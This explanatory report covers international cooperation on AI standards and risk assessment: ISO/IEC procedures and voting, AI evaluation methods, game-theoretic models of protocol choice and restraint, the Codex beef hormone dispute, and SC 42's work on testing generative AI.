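# International Cooperation on AI Standards and Risk Assessment Methods

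## Technical standards, AI tests and risk assessment: what they are and who makes them

Governments, companies and researchers in different countries cooperate on AI standards and risk assessment to agree on how to describe, test and manage artificial intelligence systems. They produce a shared vocabulary, procedures for testing models and steps for assessing risks. Each government decides separately, under its own law, whether to ban a system, license it or leave it alone.

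No single international authority governs AI, so the work is spread across many bodies. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists recommendations on AI ethics from UNESCO and the OECD (an economic forum of mostly wealthy countries), voluntary codes from the G7 and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the European Union's AI legislation, a network of government safety institutes, and a binding convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for a more central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues thought that premature. They preferred many overlapping groups because they thought no single body could keep up with the technology, and they expected the United States and China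 to find only limited common ground.

Much of the practical cooperation consists of writing technical standards, testing AI models and setting out how to assess risk. Each has its own vocabulary.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements, methods or definitions. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The official definition also requires that it be based on consensus and be for "common and repeated use" (*standard*, 2013, in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)).

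The rulebook shared by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantive issues from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). Consensus need not be unanimous. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership judges whether an objection is serious enough to count.

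A bank card issued in Brazil fits a cash machine in Poland partly because the manufacturers of both followed ISO/IEC 7810, which specifies the materials and dimensions for four sizes of identification card (ISO/IEC, 2019). The AI standard that comes up most often is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) sets out the requirements in seven clauses: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement.

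ISO/IEC 7810 is a product standard, and anyone with a ruler can check whether a card meets it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which describes how an organisation should run itself. A company certified to it can still release a model that performs badly, because the auditor examines the company's routines and not the quality of each model.

Some standards specify test methods, so that two laboratories measuring the same thing should get the same result. The procedures for checking an identification card against ISO/IEC 7810, for example, are in separate documents, including ISO/IEC 10373-1. A test method need not set a pass mark. Standards that define terms, such as those collected in Electropedia, are the most basic kind, and the other kinds depend on them. A limit on an AI system's "error rate" is of little use until the parties agree on what counts as an error and how to count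 it.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Technical standards are generally voluntary, but they gain force when people refer to them. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and a supplier who departs from it is then in breach. A government can do the same when it buys software for its hospitals or tax offices, which puts pressure on every firm that wants the business.

ISO explains that legislators can make a voluntary standard compulsory by referring to it in a technical regulation or copying it there word for word. The European Union usually takes a less strict approach. Under its regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012), a product that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

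Market access is also a major reason that standards are followed. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries. As CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* explains, each member must adopt a new European standard as its national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A manufacturer anywhere in the world who follows the European text therefore gets easier entry to all those markets. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or unsuitable. A country that prefers its own requirement may have to defend it to its trading partners.

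Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an outsider, that a product or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement. Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 now have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) lists rules on how much time an audit needs, how to choose the audit team, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. Accreditation bodies, which vouch for the certifiers, assess them against the same standard.

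### What happens in an AI evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmarks, adds to this definition that a community of researchers has adopted the set as a shared way to compare methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, one of which was GPQA-Diamond. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

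To run a multiple-choice test, an evaluator first writes the prompt, the instructions that go to the model with each question. The prompt may ask only for one letter, or it may include a few solved examples. The evaluator then sets how much the model may write before it answers, how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and whether it may use a calculator or search the web. The evaluator must also decide how to score a response when the model refuses to answer or gives two letters. The result is the share of right answers.

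Suppose a model gets 158 of the 198 questions right, or 80%. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, chance in which questions were selected gives the score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), about 2.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy on the larger pool could then plausibly lie between 74% and 85%, and another model that scores 83% may be no better. For an evaluator who cares only about these 198 questions, the uncertainty is smaller, because only the model's output varies from run to run. Two reports can therefore correctly give the same score with very different margins of error, if one estimates accuracy on the larger pool and the other estimates accuracy on these questions alone.

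Each choice made in testing a model can change its score, which is why two competent laboratories can publish different results for the same model. A fair comparison requires testing every model under identical conditions, but an evaluator who wants to find out whether a model could do something dangerous needs the conditions that suit that model best. This second task, called capability elicitation, involves adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows the most the model can do. Both concerns appear in the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of ten government members, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

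A carefully run test can still measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular programming-tutorial site. The top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Their scores are very stable and anyone can reproduce them, but they reflect memory of particular solutions, so they do not show that the models can write code.

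Not every evaluation uses a benchmark. In red-team testing, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. In agent evaluations, the AI carries out long tasks with tools, and the result depends heavily on the software around the model. The Network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers neither of these, nor the interpretation of results. Even for simpler benchmark tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published with a draft that was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

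### Risk assessment as a chain

Test results often feed into a risk assessment, which identifies possible harms, analyses their likelihood and severity, and compares the risk with a criterion. Organisations then normally treat the risk and later review the whole process.

A hypothetical hospital wants software to rank arriving patients by urgency. The staff identify a possible harm, which is that the software might rank a heart attack as minor. From old records, they estimate that this would happen once per 10,000 patients, or five times a year if the hospital sees 50,000 patients. Doctors judge that one in five of these errors would delay treatment enough to kill or permanently injure the patient, so the hospital should expect one such death or injury a year.

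Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the criterion. If the software must do no worse than the nurses who rank patients now, and their mistakes cause two grave harms a year, it passes. If it may cause at most one grave harm in ten years, the same estimate is ten times too high. The hospital might then treat the risk by having a nurse recheck everyone the software ranks low. If this catches four errors in five, the expected harm falls to one in five years, which is still too high under the stricter criterion, and the rechecks take up some of the time the software was meant to save. A year later, the hospital would review whether the patients or the software had changed.

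Estimating how often the software errs and how many errors the nurse catches is technical work, and people who disagree about those figures can run another test. But the criterion is a value judgement. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a trade association's list of standards terms, defines safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm", and measurement cannot determine what is unacceptable.

The other links combine technical questions with value judgments. Engineers can search for ways the software fails, but somebody has to decide whose harms to count, and whether to count only deaths or also longer waits for patients who speak the local language poorly. Judging severity requires medical facts and a choice about how to weigh one death against a hundred lesser injuries. Anyone who simply multiplies likelihood by severity makes that choice implicitly, because the method treats a rare catastrophe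 and frequent small harms as equal whenever the products match.

The technical links are weaker for the most capable general-purpose models than for the hospital's software. There are no past records of the worst harms from which to estimate how often they occur. Developers understand little about how their models operate, according to an expert report that Kerry and colleagues quote, and a model's abilities can grow after release when third parties train it further. The criterion for these models is usually called a risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which a developer or government must act.

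### Who writes the documents, and who votes

Often one group drafts a standard and another votes on it. In ISO, working groups of specialists write the drafts, and ISO asks them to act as independent experts, not national delegates. National bodies, each representing one country, vote on the drafts. BSI represents Britain and ANSI represents the United States.

The standards bodies publish their voting rules: ISO and IEC in their joint rulebook, the European bodies in CEN-CENELEC (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency in ITU (2024) and the engineers' association in IEEE's *Standards Board Operations Manual*. The bodies in the last three rows of the table differ in that their members are governments or government institutes, and they produce guidance, recommendations or treaties.

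| Body | Kind | Who votes | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | UN treaty organisation, 194 member states | Member states on texts with policy or regulatory implications; on other texts companies may also object | Policy texts: 70% of replies in favour, then no opposition at the meeting. Other texts: at most one member state against |
| ISO and IEC | Worldwide federations of national bodies | National bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
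| CEN and CENELEC | European federations of national bodies | National bodies, with weighting | CEN: 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population. CENELEC: a majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes |
| IEEE | Professional association of engineers | Individuals or organisations, one vote each | 75% of ballots returned and 75% approval, then approval by the Standards Board |
| The Network | Government AI institutes | Member institutes | Agreement among the members on joint guidance |
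| OECD | Intergovernmental forum | Member governments | Consensus |
| Council of Europe | Intergovernmental human rights organisation | Member governments, which adopt treaties; each state then decides whether to join | Two-thirds of votes cast, including a majority of all members |

A country's formal influence differs between standards bodies. In a joint ISO/IEC committee, a small country's vote equals China's, whereas CEN takes population into account. When the European Commission has requested the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count of only the "Blue-type" members, the national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, and that count decides the result. IEEE gives governments no special standing. Under its *Standards Board Bylaws*, a ministry can join a project as an organisation, alongside companies and universities, and its operations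 manual limits any single interest group to a third of the voters.

The ITU has more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations among its members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and they have real influence over ordinary technical texts. These are approved if nobody raises a substantive comment within four weeks. But ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) contains a clause that matters a great deal for AI, and the edition of the procedure now in force, ITU (2024), left it unchanged. If a single government at the meeting declares that a text has policy or regulatory implications, the fast approval stops. The text then goes back for another round or moves to a slower route, where one government's opposition is enough to block it.

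## Why states may agree on methods before they agree on rules

The ITU's separate routes for technical and policy texts reflect a common belief that governments settle technical questions easily because they give up little by doing so. Political scientists have debated this belief since the 1940s. It holds for some technical questions but not others, and basic game theory helps to tell which.

### Functionalism and regime complexes

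The political scientist David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, after the League of Nations had failed to prevent the war. He disagreed with British scholars who wanted to start the peace with a federation, in which countries would hand part of their power to a common government. In his theory, functionalism, governments set up a separate international agency for each practical need they share, such as shipping or disease control, and the need determines what the agency does and whom it serves. He admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public corporation set up in the 1930s to build dams and sell electricity, whose territory followed a river basin across state borders.

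Mitrany had high hopes for such agencies. Rosenboim's *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (2013) explains that Mitrany expected habits of cooperation to spread from international business to governments and eventually to "make frontiers meaningless". He advised the multinational company Unilever from 1943 to 1960, partly because he wanted to bring business and government closer together.

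According to functionalism, countries can cooperate on a task even when they cannot agree on a constitution, and enough shared tasks will eventually change how governments treat each other. The ITU dates from 1865, and its members coordinated telegraph, telephone and radio traffic before, between and after the two world wars. This is good evidence that countries can cooperate on shared tasks, but rather poor evidence that such cooperation leads to peace.

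Later scholars kept the focus on tasks but were much less hopeful. Writing about climate change in 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor described a regime complex, a loose set of institutions that deal with parts of the same problem, with none in charge of the others. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, applies the idea to AI. Klein and Patrick see three advantages. Different institutions can work on different problems at once. Each can choose its members, so a few countries can take on a task that suits them without waiting for the whole UN. Governments can also begin without a treaty, which Klein and Patrick thought impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They also warn that institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and that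 a government that dislikes one body's answer can take the question to another, known as forum shopping.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021), researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, reached a similar view in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. They drew on eight roundtables with officials and experts from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. They identified regulatory policy, standards and joint research as the most promising areas for cooperation, but expected differences in legal tradition to prevent full convergence on regulation. Trade, security interests and democratic values link all seven governments, and the researchers counted China's use of AI among the reasons for them to work together, so the roundtables are evidence of what participants from friendly governments think they can agree on.

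In their 2025 article, Kerry and colleagues used the internet as a model because a loose collection of technical organisations sets its protocols with little government involvement. They acknowledged that AI raises far more questions of public policy than connecting computers does, but that difference probably matters more than they allowed. A computer that doesn't follow the internet's protocols cannot connect, so its owner has every reason to comply, whereas few rules about AI give people such a direct incentive to follow them.

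### Choosing a test and choosing restraint

Suppose two governments each run a laboratory that tests AI models. State 1 has built its laboratory around protocol A, a particular set of prompts, settings and scoring rules, and State 2 has built its own around protocol B. If both use the same protocol, each can rely on the other's results, and developers need to go through testing only once. If they use different protocols, they get neither benefit. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to State 1 and the second is its value to State 2, in arbitrary units.

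| | State 2 uses A | State 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both states have settled on A. State 2 gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both used B, but it would get 0 if it switched to B alone. State 1 would also drop to 0 by switching alone, so the agreement holds without inspectors or penalties. The same is true if both have settled on B. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

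Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give a real example of what happens when standards don't match. When fire spread through Baltimore early in the twentieth century, fire companies came to help from Washington, Philadelphia and New York. Most of them could only watch, because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Once a city needed its neighbours' help, it gained nothing from having its own connector.

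The agreement still leaves a dispute over A or B, which can make both governments worse off. Suppose they cannot settle it and each chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two protocols. If State 1 picks A with probability p, State 2 expects 2p from choosing A and 3(1 − p) from choosing B, which are equal when p is 3/5. By the same reasoning, State 2 picks A with probability 2/5. They then choose the same protocol only 12 times in 25, and each expects a payoff of 1.2, which is less than the 2 that the losing side gets under an agreed protocol. If they tossed a coin to choose one protocol for both, each would expect 2.5. Much of the value of a standards committee lies in getting the parties to make a common choice, even one that favors one side.

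Now let the same two governments decide whether to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development or race ahead with it.

| | State 2 restrains | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose whether to race or show restraint. If State 2 shows restraint, State 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. State 1 does better by racing either way, and State 2 faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both showed restraint. A promise does not help, because each state has a reason to break it.

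The governments can sustain restraint if they face the choice repeatedly and can detect cheating. Suppose each government holds back until it catches the other racing, then races in every later round. Suppose also that cheating stays hidden for k rounds, and that each government gives the next round a weight of δ relative to the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1. A government that cheats gets 4 in each of the k rounds and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round. The total discounted payoff is 3/(1 − δ) from restraint and (4 − 2δᵏ)/(1 − δ) from cheating, so restraint is at least as good only if δᵏ is at least one half.

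A government with δ = 0.8 will therefore keep the agreement if its rival would catch it cheating within three rounds, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. It will cheat if detection takes four rounds, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Verification helps by reducing k, the number of rounds before detection. Governments do not need verification to agree on a test protocol, because each one benefits only if others know which protocol it uses.

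The first table makes technical cooperation look easier than it is, partly because it covers the choice of protocol but not honest reporting. A government that has adopted protocol A can still publish a flattering score for a favoured national company, and its incentive to do so has the structure shown in the second table. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing for the choice of method but not for the reporting of results.

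The zeros may also be too low. Two governments that keep separate protocols might each still get something, say 2.2, because neither has to rebuild its laboratory. State 2 would then refuse A, which gives it only 2, and State 1 would refuse B for the same reason. They would keep separate protocols, for a total of 4.4, even though a common one would produce 5. Electrical plugs are in roughly this position. Büthe and Mattli point out that a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new outlets in every home in many countries. State 1 could pay State 2 to accept A, but somebody would have to arrange the payment. Rivals have a further reason not to match, since some AI safety methods could help the other side build stronger systems.

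### Who gets to choose between A and B

*Global Communications and National Power* (1991), by the political scientist Krasner, compares disputes of this kind in broadcasting, radio frequency allocation, telecommunications such as telephone and satellite links, and remote sensing (observing the ground from space). It concludes that governments' main difficulty was choosing among arrangements that would benefit them all. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and both common protocols in the first table lie on it.

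Krasner found little conflict where governments wanted only to avoid a bad outcome, as with radio frequencies before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s. New technology then changed which countries were powerful and what they wanted, and both fields became contested. Governments still needed and made common arrangements, but relative bargaining power mostly decided whose preference won. In broadcasting and remote sensing, governments disagreed on basic principles and power was very uneven, so they never formed a common regime. The stronger states did as they pleased because, for example, a country with a satellite can photograph the ground without anyone's consent.

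Krasner's cases suggest that a subject can become controversial even when engineers handle it. In both fields that began calmly, disputes later arose over who would gain. AI testing could well go the same way as more money depends on the results.

Büthe and Mattli agree that the choice between A and B creates winners and losers, but they doubt that national power decides it in private standards bodies. They surveyed standards managers at manufacturing firms in the US, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK in 2001 and 2002, and 1,385 replied. Large majorities of both American and European respondents expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level, but 93% of Europeans thought it should, compared with only 52% of Americans. Firms from two equally powerful economies should have had similar views if national power settled the matter, and there should have been no lasting gap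 if engineers simply found the best technical answer.

They attribute this to how well a country's institutions fit those of ISO and IEC. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells firms about new international projects early and gets them to agree on a single position. In the US, hundreds of standards organisations compete and sell their documents, so they tend to keep what they learn for their own members. Early notice matters because an ISO or IEC committee does not reopen what it settled at an earlier stage unless members reject the whole draft. By the firms' own accounts, even the first proposals for international standards were closer to existing practice at European firms than at American ones.

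Europe's advantage may also come from voting, since ISO and IEC give each country one vote on the final text and Europe has many countries. The gap in first proposals suggests that final votes are only part of the explanation, though the survey cannot rule them out. The survey is also old and covers industries such as chemicals, steel and medical devices, and AI software may work differently. Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that American interests tend to prevail in international financial rules, where American institutions are the better organised. Europe's advantage in product standards therefore comes from a particular kind of organisation, which other countries could copy.

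### Beef hormones and the duty to assess risk

Governments can share methods of risk assessment as well as test protocols, and they have long done so in food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995), a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies that writes food standards, met in Rome in July 1995. Its members endorsed in principle an expert report on risk analysis, including definitions of risk assessment, and asked governments to comment on the terms. They also confirmed by a large majority that science should be the basis of food standards, though the European Community objected to the wording.

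The same meeting then considered maximum residue limits for five hormones that farmers in some countries use to make cattle grow faster. A residue limit is the most of a substance that may remain in food. The European Community's ban on the hormones dated from 1988, and Hansard (1995) records a British minister telling Parliament that it also covered imported meat. Some delegations wanted to decide based on the available science, while others wanted to weigh other factors and wait for a conference the Community was organising.

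Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate, but the motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record of the session. Fourteen EU members voted for the motion and none against. Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all large beef exporters, voted against it. The members then held a secret ballot at the request of the United States and adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 69 members that took part voted in favor. The European Community's observer complained that a secret ballot contradicted the Commission's call for transparency and cast doubt on the value of its standards.

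The hormones seem to have been an exception. On pesticide residues, the same record shows reservations from Spain and Germany but no ballot. Ordinary technical work continued on other issues, while the hormones were the one issue on which governments had already taken opposite political positions at home.

Codex limits do not bind governments directly, but the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which took effect at the start of 1995, made them more important. As Büthe (2008) explains in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards*, a government that follows a Codex standard is safe from legal challenge under the agreement. A government may choose stricter protection, but it must base the measure on scientific principles and evidence, and it must assess risk using techniques from the relevant international organisations. A vote in a technical meeting could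 therefore help to decide a trade dispute, and the negotiators understood that they were giving legal weight to standards that Codex had not yet written.

The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO in 1996. The panel found that the ban did not rest on science, a risk assessment or international standards. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the finding that the ban broke the agreement. According to the USTR, the US trade office, it also found that countries have broad discretion over their level of protection if they meet the agreement's requirements. The European Commission (1998) welcomed the ruling because it reversed two of the panel's three conclusions, but accepted that the ban still had to be based on a risk assessment.

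Both sides could thus claim some success, and neither changed its policy much. According to TheCattleSite's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat*, the United States and Canada won permission in 1999 to impose 100% duties on European exports worth US$116.8 million and CAN$11.3 million. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive that kept restrictions on the hormones and cited a new scientific risk assessment in support.

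The shared duty forced the EU to produce evidence and gave the two sides something definite to argue about, but it did not settle how much risk to accept from a hormone in beef. That was a value judgement, like the hospital's choice of criterion, and governments and companies already disagree in the same way over thresholds for AI.

### What critics say

Mitrany assumed that the policies of a functional agency would be "technically self-determined", meaning that the task would determine the policy and nobody would contest it. Theiler (2022) notes that several critics call this antidemocratic and naive, and defends Mitrany only in part. The dissertation *The Politics of International Standardization* presents evidence that the same negotiating dynamics shape standards and other political decisions. This could easily happen with AI. A developer whose models often refuse to answer will want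 a benchmark to leave refusals out of the score, and a country whose models work best in its own language will want questions in that language.

The critics are right that choosing methods involves a political dispute, which the 3 and the 2 in the first payoff table represent. But both parties lose if they walk away, which gives them a reason to keep negotiating that a government tempted to race ahead lacks. ISO and IEC procedures also narrow the dispute, because committees can overrule objections made without a technical reason. However, Büthe and Mattli expected rich countries and industry to dominate, because participants must pay for travel, staff time and expertise. Technical procedures may make disputes milder partly by keeping out people who would have disagreed more strongly.

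George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most of their treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. Perfect compliance with a shallow agreement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the same states would comply with a deep one.

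This fits the two tables well. Two governments could use protocol A faithfully for twenty years without either ever having to resist a temptation to cheat, so their record would be no evidence that they could keep a promise to restrain AI development. It would also be a mistake to read trust into that record, as functionalists are inclined to do.

Shallow agreements can still be worth having. Moving from different protocols to a common one raises the two states' payoffs from 0 each to 3 and 2, and State 2 has to change what it does by giving up its own method. Common test methods also matter to deeper agreements. If two governments agree to hold back models above some level of dangerous capability, they need a way to tell when a model has crossed it. Without a common test, a suspected breach turns into an argument about measurement, and k in the second game grows while they argue. Agreeing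 on the test in advance removes this source of delay, but the test is of little use for verification unless inspectors have access to the other side's models. The best case for starting with methods is that they can support deeper agreements, but this depends on governments later deciding to use them for something harder.

Narrow work on methods might also replace the harder decision about rules. Büthe and Mattli observe that good product standards can make government regulation leaner or even unnecessary. They mean this as an advantage, and it often is, but it also gives a company that dislikes regulation a reason to support a voluntary standard and then tell legislators that the problem is being handled. The same few experts may staff negotiations on both methods and rules. Forum shopping makes the problem worse, because a government can answer demands for a treaty by pointing to its membership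 of several technical groups.

How serious this worry is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Binding limits on AI development have been a distant prospect between the United States and China, so joint technical work seems unlikely to displace a treaty there. The worry is stronger within a single country, because a legislature can act without anyone else's consent and a promise of voluntary standards may be enough to make it wait. The hormone dispute shows that technical work can also lead to binding rules, since Codex limits began as voluntary texts and the WTO agreement later gave them legal force. Whether narrow work delays rules or supplies them seems to vary from case to case, and theory alone cannot settle the question.

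### Five questions for each case

The argument makes predictions that can be checked against actual cooperation on AI. The first question is whether the parties reached an agreement at all. A published text that identifiable parties adopted counts as one, but a statement that work will begin does not, however many governments sign it.

One sign of a deep agreement is that a government or company gave up its own method or did something it would otherwise have avoided. Another is that the text settles the contested choice, such as a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk, instead of leaving it to each party.

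The speed of agreement matters relative to the pace of the technology. A committee that takes four years to agree on a test may finish after developers have replaced the systems the test was meant for.

Laws, contracts, certificates and published test results can all show that a text was used. A text that nobody refers to has coordinated nothing, though another agreement can suddenly give an old document new importance, as happened with the Codex limits.

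The last question is who was absent. A country that misses the early stages of an ISO or IEC project has little chance to reopen them, and poorer countries are the most likely to miss them. Leaving out a rival makes agreement easier and faster, so a group of allies can do well on the first three questions while the country whose AI worries them most keeps using its own methods.

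## ISO and IEC: worldwide AI standards by committee consensus

ISO and IEC write their general AI standards in subcommittee 42 of Joint Technical Committee 1, their joint committee for information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). In Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 members voted to create SC 42 and appointed Wael William Diab, from the United States, as chair, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, where its members added societal concerns to the programme in response to comments from ISO's management board.

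ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, 6 published documents and 22 in development. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members, 26 observers, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. By April 2026 it had published 45 documents, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue page from the retailer iTeh Standards.

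SC 42 has five working groups, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI, and computing methods. It runs six more jointly with other committees, on software testing, health, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance. More than 800 experts take part. Outside organisations can see documents and contribute but cannot vote. ISO lists the WTO, the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among these organisations.

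### From proposal to publication

A draft normally passes through six numbered stages, sometimes after a preliminary one. The table draws on ISO's stage codes and *ISO Standards lifecycle*, a summary by the consultancy Critical Catalyst. It also draws on rules that took effect in October 2026, as presented by 濱岡 (2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains them.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on | Usual time |
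|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Members explore an idea that is not ready for a project | Somebody turns it into a proposal | ISO and IEC cancel it after 24 months |
| 10 Proposal | Participating members vote on a scope and purpose | Two-thirds of those voting, with at least five promising experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides |
| 20 Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft | Agreement in the group | No fixed period |
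| 30 Committee | National bodies comment and the group revises | Consensus, as the committee's leaders judge it | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| 40 Enquiry | All ISO and IEC members may vote | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| 50 Approval | Members vote on the final text | Same as at enquiry | 8 weeks, skipped if enquiry led to no technical change |
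| 60 Publication | ISO and IEC publish the text | | Weeks to a few months |

At the enquiry stage, the limit on negative votes is often harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. Suppose all 49 participating members of SC 42 vote and nobody else does. The two-thirds rule requires 33 votes in favour, but 13 votes against would defeat the draft, so it needs 37. Votes from countries outside the committee would change these numbers, and abstentions don't count.

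SC 42 starts projects and sets target dates at its plenary meetings, which seem to produce little open conflict. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records 34 resolutions, with unanimity as the default. The lack of open conflict is weak evidence that members agree on content, because they argue over wording in the working groups and in their comments on drafts.

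Each national body prepares its position in a mirror committee at home, according to BIS, the Indian standards body. Its members need not be officials. In Singapore, the co-chairs are an executive of the consulting firm KPMG and a director of AI Singapore, a national research programme, according to IMDA, the government's information and media agency. A country's vote in SC 42 may therefore reflect the views of its industry and researchers more than its government's negotiating position, which probably helps explain why SC 42 can work while governments disagree.

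A committee can choose a technical specification instead of an International Standard when a subject is still changing or members are not ready to agree on a full standard. A technical specification skips the enquiry stage and needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting in a final ballot. Technical reports, which only give information, are easier to approve.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8 and the testing of chatbots

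SC 42 is using this shorter route for ISO/IEC 42119-8, its project on testing generative AI. The document would cover systems that take a text prompt and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, argues that the document is needed because existing methods are fragmented and SC 42's general testing documents offer no specific guidance for these systems. A common method would let a buyer compare two test reports on the same product.

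Testers following the document would choose suitable methods (benchmarks, red teaming or both), cover certain concerns, analyse the results and record how the test went. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which testers adapt in response to the system's answers. It excludes data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model).

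The proposal also excludes specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, so two testers could follow the same method and both report no failures on very different amounts of evidence. If a tester sends 50 prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and sees no harmful answer, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. With 3,000 prompts and no harmful answer, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The two reports would be comparable only if they also stated the number of prompts and readers knew how to interpret it.

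There are decent reasons to leave the number out. A bank's chatbot and a game's chatbot need different levels of assurance. The calculation also doesn't apply to red teaming, where the prompts are deliberately unusual. A minimum would favour companies that can afford large tests, and countries would have to settle that dispute before publishing anything.

Singapore proposed the project. According to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), it builds on IMDA's testing frameworks, including the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications that use language models. If SC 42 adopts similar methods, Singapore's testers will have less to change than testers elsewhere. In the payoff table for protocols A and B, Singapore would get 3. Singapore has one vote, like every other member, but Büthe and Mattli found that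 influence comes from arriving early with a worked-out method, as Singapore did.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is also contributing to the project. It describes the project's central question as what makes a benchmark useful. The consortium has relevant experience and also an interest in an answer that suits its products.

Members finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). SC 42 discussed the project at its plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue still listed it as an approved project for a technical specification, at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage. It was then unpublished and not on course to become a full International Standard, although Singapore's announcement had called it an international standard.

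### What ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 ask of an organisation

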